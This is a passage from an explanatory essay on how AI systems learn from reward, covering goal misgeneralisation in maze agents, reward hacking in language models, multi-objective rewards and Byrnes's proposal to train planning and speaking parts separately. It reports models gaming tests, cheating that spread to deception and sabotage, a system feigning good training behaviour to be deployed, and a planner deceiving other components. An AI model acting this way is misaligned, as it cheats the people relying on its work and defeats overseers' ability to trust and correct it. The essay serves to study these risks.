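Real agents did not learn colour and shape equally easily, and shape usually mattered more in these mazes. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward was the same for both features in each case, so it can't explain which one the agent came to pursue. These were small networks in simple mazes, but language models go through more stages of training than these agents did.

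### What models learn from exploiting a reward

The CoinRun agent earned too little reward because it pursued the wrong goal. A system can also earn plenty of reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that just outputs the answers the tests check for. Järviniemi counts such cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as reward-seeking. Turner doesn't, because a model can aim to pass the tests without aiming for the reward.

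In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this kind of cheating can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. They taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people about its aims, cooperate with users who wanted to cause harm, and attempt sabotage, none of which had been rewarded. When the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

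The model therefore learned different things from being rewarded for the same actions, depending on how its instructions described them. Reward probably strengthened a general willingness to break rules in one case and a habit of following odd instructions in the other. The researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating was possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 after training models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks.

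Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds described in text. Each world had a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In one world, every model took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 28.1 there but a hidden score of 13.4. In a boat race with rewards for crossing certain squares, the same model moved back and forth over one square instead of completing laps.

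The researchers had not told the models what the task was, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 of a model that had worked out the task without being told. They also trained smaller models on the visible reward. This widened the gap between the two scores, because the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and never discovered the safe one.

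Good behaviour can be misleading too. In another grid world, a Qwen model got an excellent hidden score for not resisting an interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that shut it down for an object to collect. It walked onto the square on purpose and concluded that it must have picked the object up.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three motives that could all lead to high reward in training. A system might want the reward, have a collection of habits that happen to earn it, or have some unrelated long-term goal. In the last case, it could behave well in training so that developers would go on to use it.

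More varied training helps to rule out habits like running to the right in CoinRun, but it could create a different problem in a more general system by making reward-seeking more likely. This is still a hypothesis, which *Physics of RL* (2026) derives from a simple mathematical model. If a system practises mazes, poems and programming, reward strengthens each specific habit in only one kind of task, while working out what brings reward is useful in all of them.

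### What each explanation warns of

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as an encouraging example. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues liken it to a well-known thought experiment in which an extremely intelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They criticise Silver and colleagues for calling for general AI without discussing safety or suggesting a suitable reward. In their own milder example, a program that trades a household's solar power might learn, without being asked to, to bluff in the market because bluffing saves money.

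The warning holds even if Turner is right that machines need not seek reward. Money and helpers would be as useful to a machine whose goal was to collect white stones as to one whose goal was to collect round pebbles. The single-reward explanation may therefore predict a machine's abilities better than its goals. Some of those abilities, such as persuasion and gathering resources, are worrying whatever the goal is.

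Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible increased its reward. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Because specialised goals are easy to measure, they also make a system easier to inspect. An engineer can test a crocodile detector without guessing the whole machine's goal. But testing parts separately may not show how they behave together. Anyone who had examined only the CoinRun agent's critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. A planner and a speech system might each pass every test and still mislead a customer together, once the planner controls what the speech system says.

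### Keeping several objectives in view

Vamplew and colleagues propose a compromise. Designers would give a machine a list of separate rewards, such as a self-driving car's rewards for speed, low energy use and avoiding harm, along with a rule for trading them off. The machine would then work as follows:

1. It learns the best behaviour for each of many possible trade-offs.
2. It selects the behaviour that fits the current rule and carries it out.
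3. People review the results, either regularly or after an accident.
4. They change the rule, train the machine further or add an objective they had overlooked.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that a machine that scores each goal separately could explain its choices. It could report that it went left because this halved the chance of hitting somebody, though it took a few seconds longer, whereas a machine with only a combined score could report little more than that going left scored higher. The machine with separate scores could also switch to a behaviour it had already learned if people's priorities changed.

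They acknowledge that the method needs more computing power, and more still as designers add objectives, and that it accounts for less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. When a reader asked why splitting the reward into several channels would be an especially good way to teach a machine human values, they answered that companies will probably build reward-based systems anyway, and that a single suitable reward is very hard to specify. *Scalar reward is not enough* also concedes that a machine more intelligent than people might deceive its reviewers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

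Separate rewards would also not necessarily prevent goal misgeneralisation. Rewarding the CoinRun agent separately for getting the coin and staying alive would not have helped, because the coin and the wall would still have been in the same place during training. A machine could likewise learn a substitute for each of its objectives. But recording each objective separately would make some failures easier to notice, since a low score for safety would be visible even when the score for speed was high.

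### One signal for planning, another for speaking

The songbird's two signals gave Byrnes the idea of training different parts of a machine with different signals, according to what each part does. He imagines an AI system that is designing a better solar panel and also tells people about its work. If one reward trains the whole system, the system may put too much weight on the panel and choose its words to manipulate people into helping. He suggests giving the part that chooses words a separate reward, which would depend on how clearly and honestly it communicates and not on the panel.

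Byrnes admits that he has no specific plan for doing this. Someone would have to judge which statements were honest, and a system rewarded for sounding honest might learn only to sound honest. The parts could also conflict, since a planner aiming for a better panel might try to deceive the speaking part or interfere with it.

Byrnes worries most about a stage of training he calls the "Fraught Valley". At first, the planner is too incompetent to undermine the rest of the system. Later, if all goes well, it understands why its designers kept the parts separate and has no wish to interfere. In between, it may be capable enough to interfere before it has acquired good motives. Designers could shorten this stage by making the other parts harder to corrupt and by teaching good motives early. Byrnes thinks this might be possible, but expects it to be "a terrifying awful mess".
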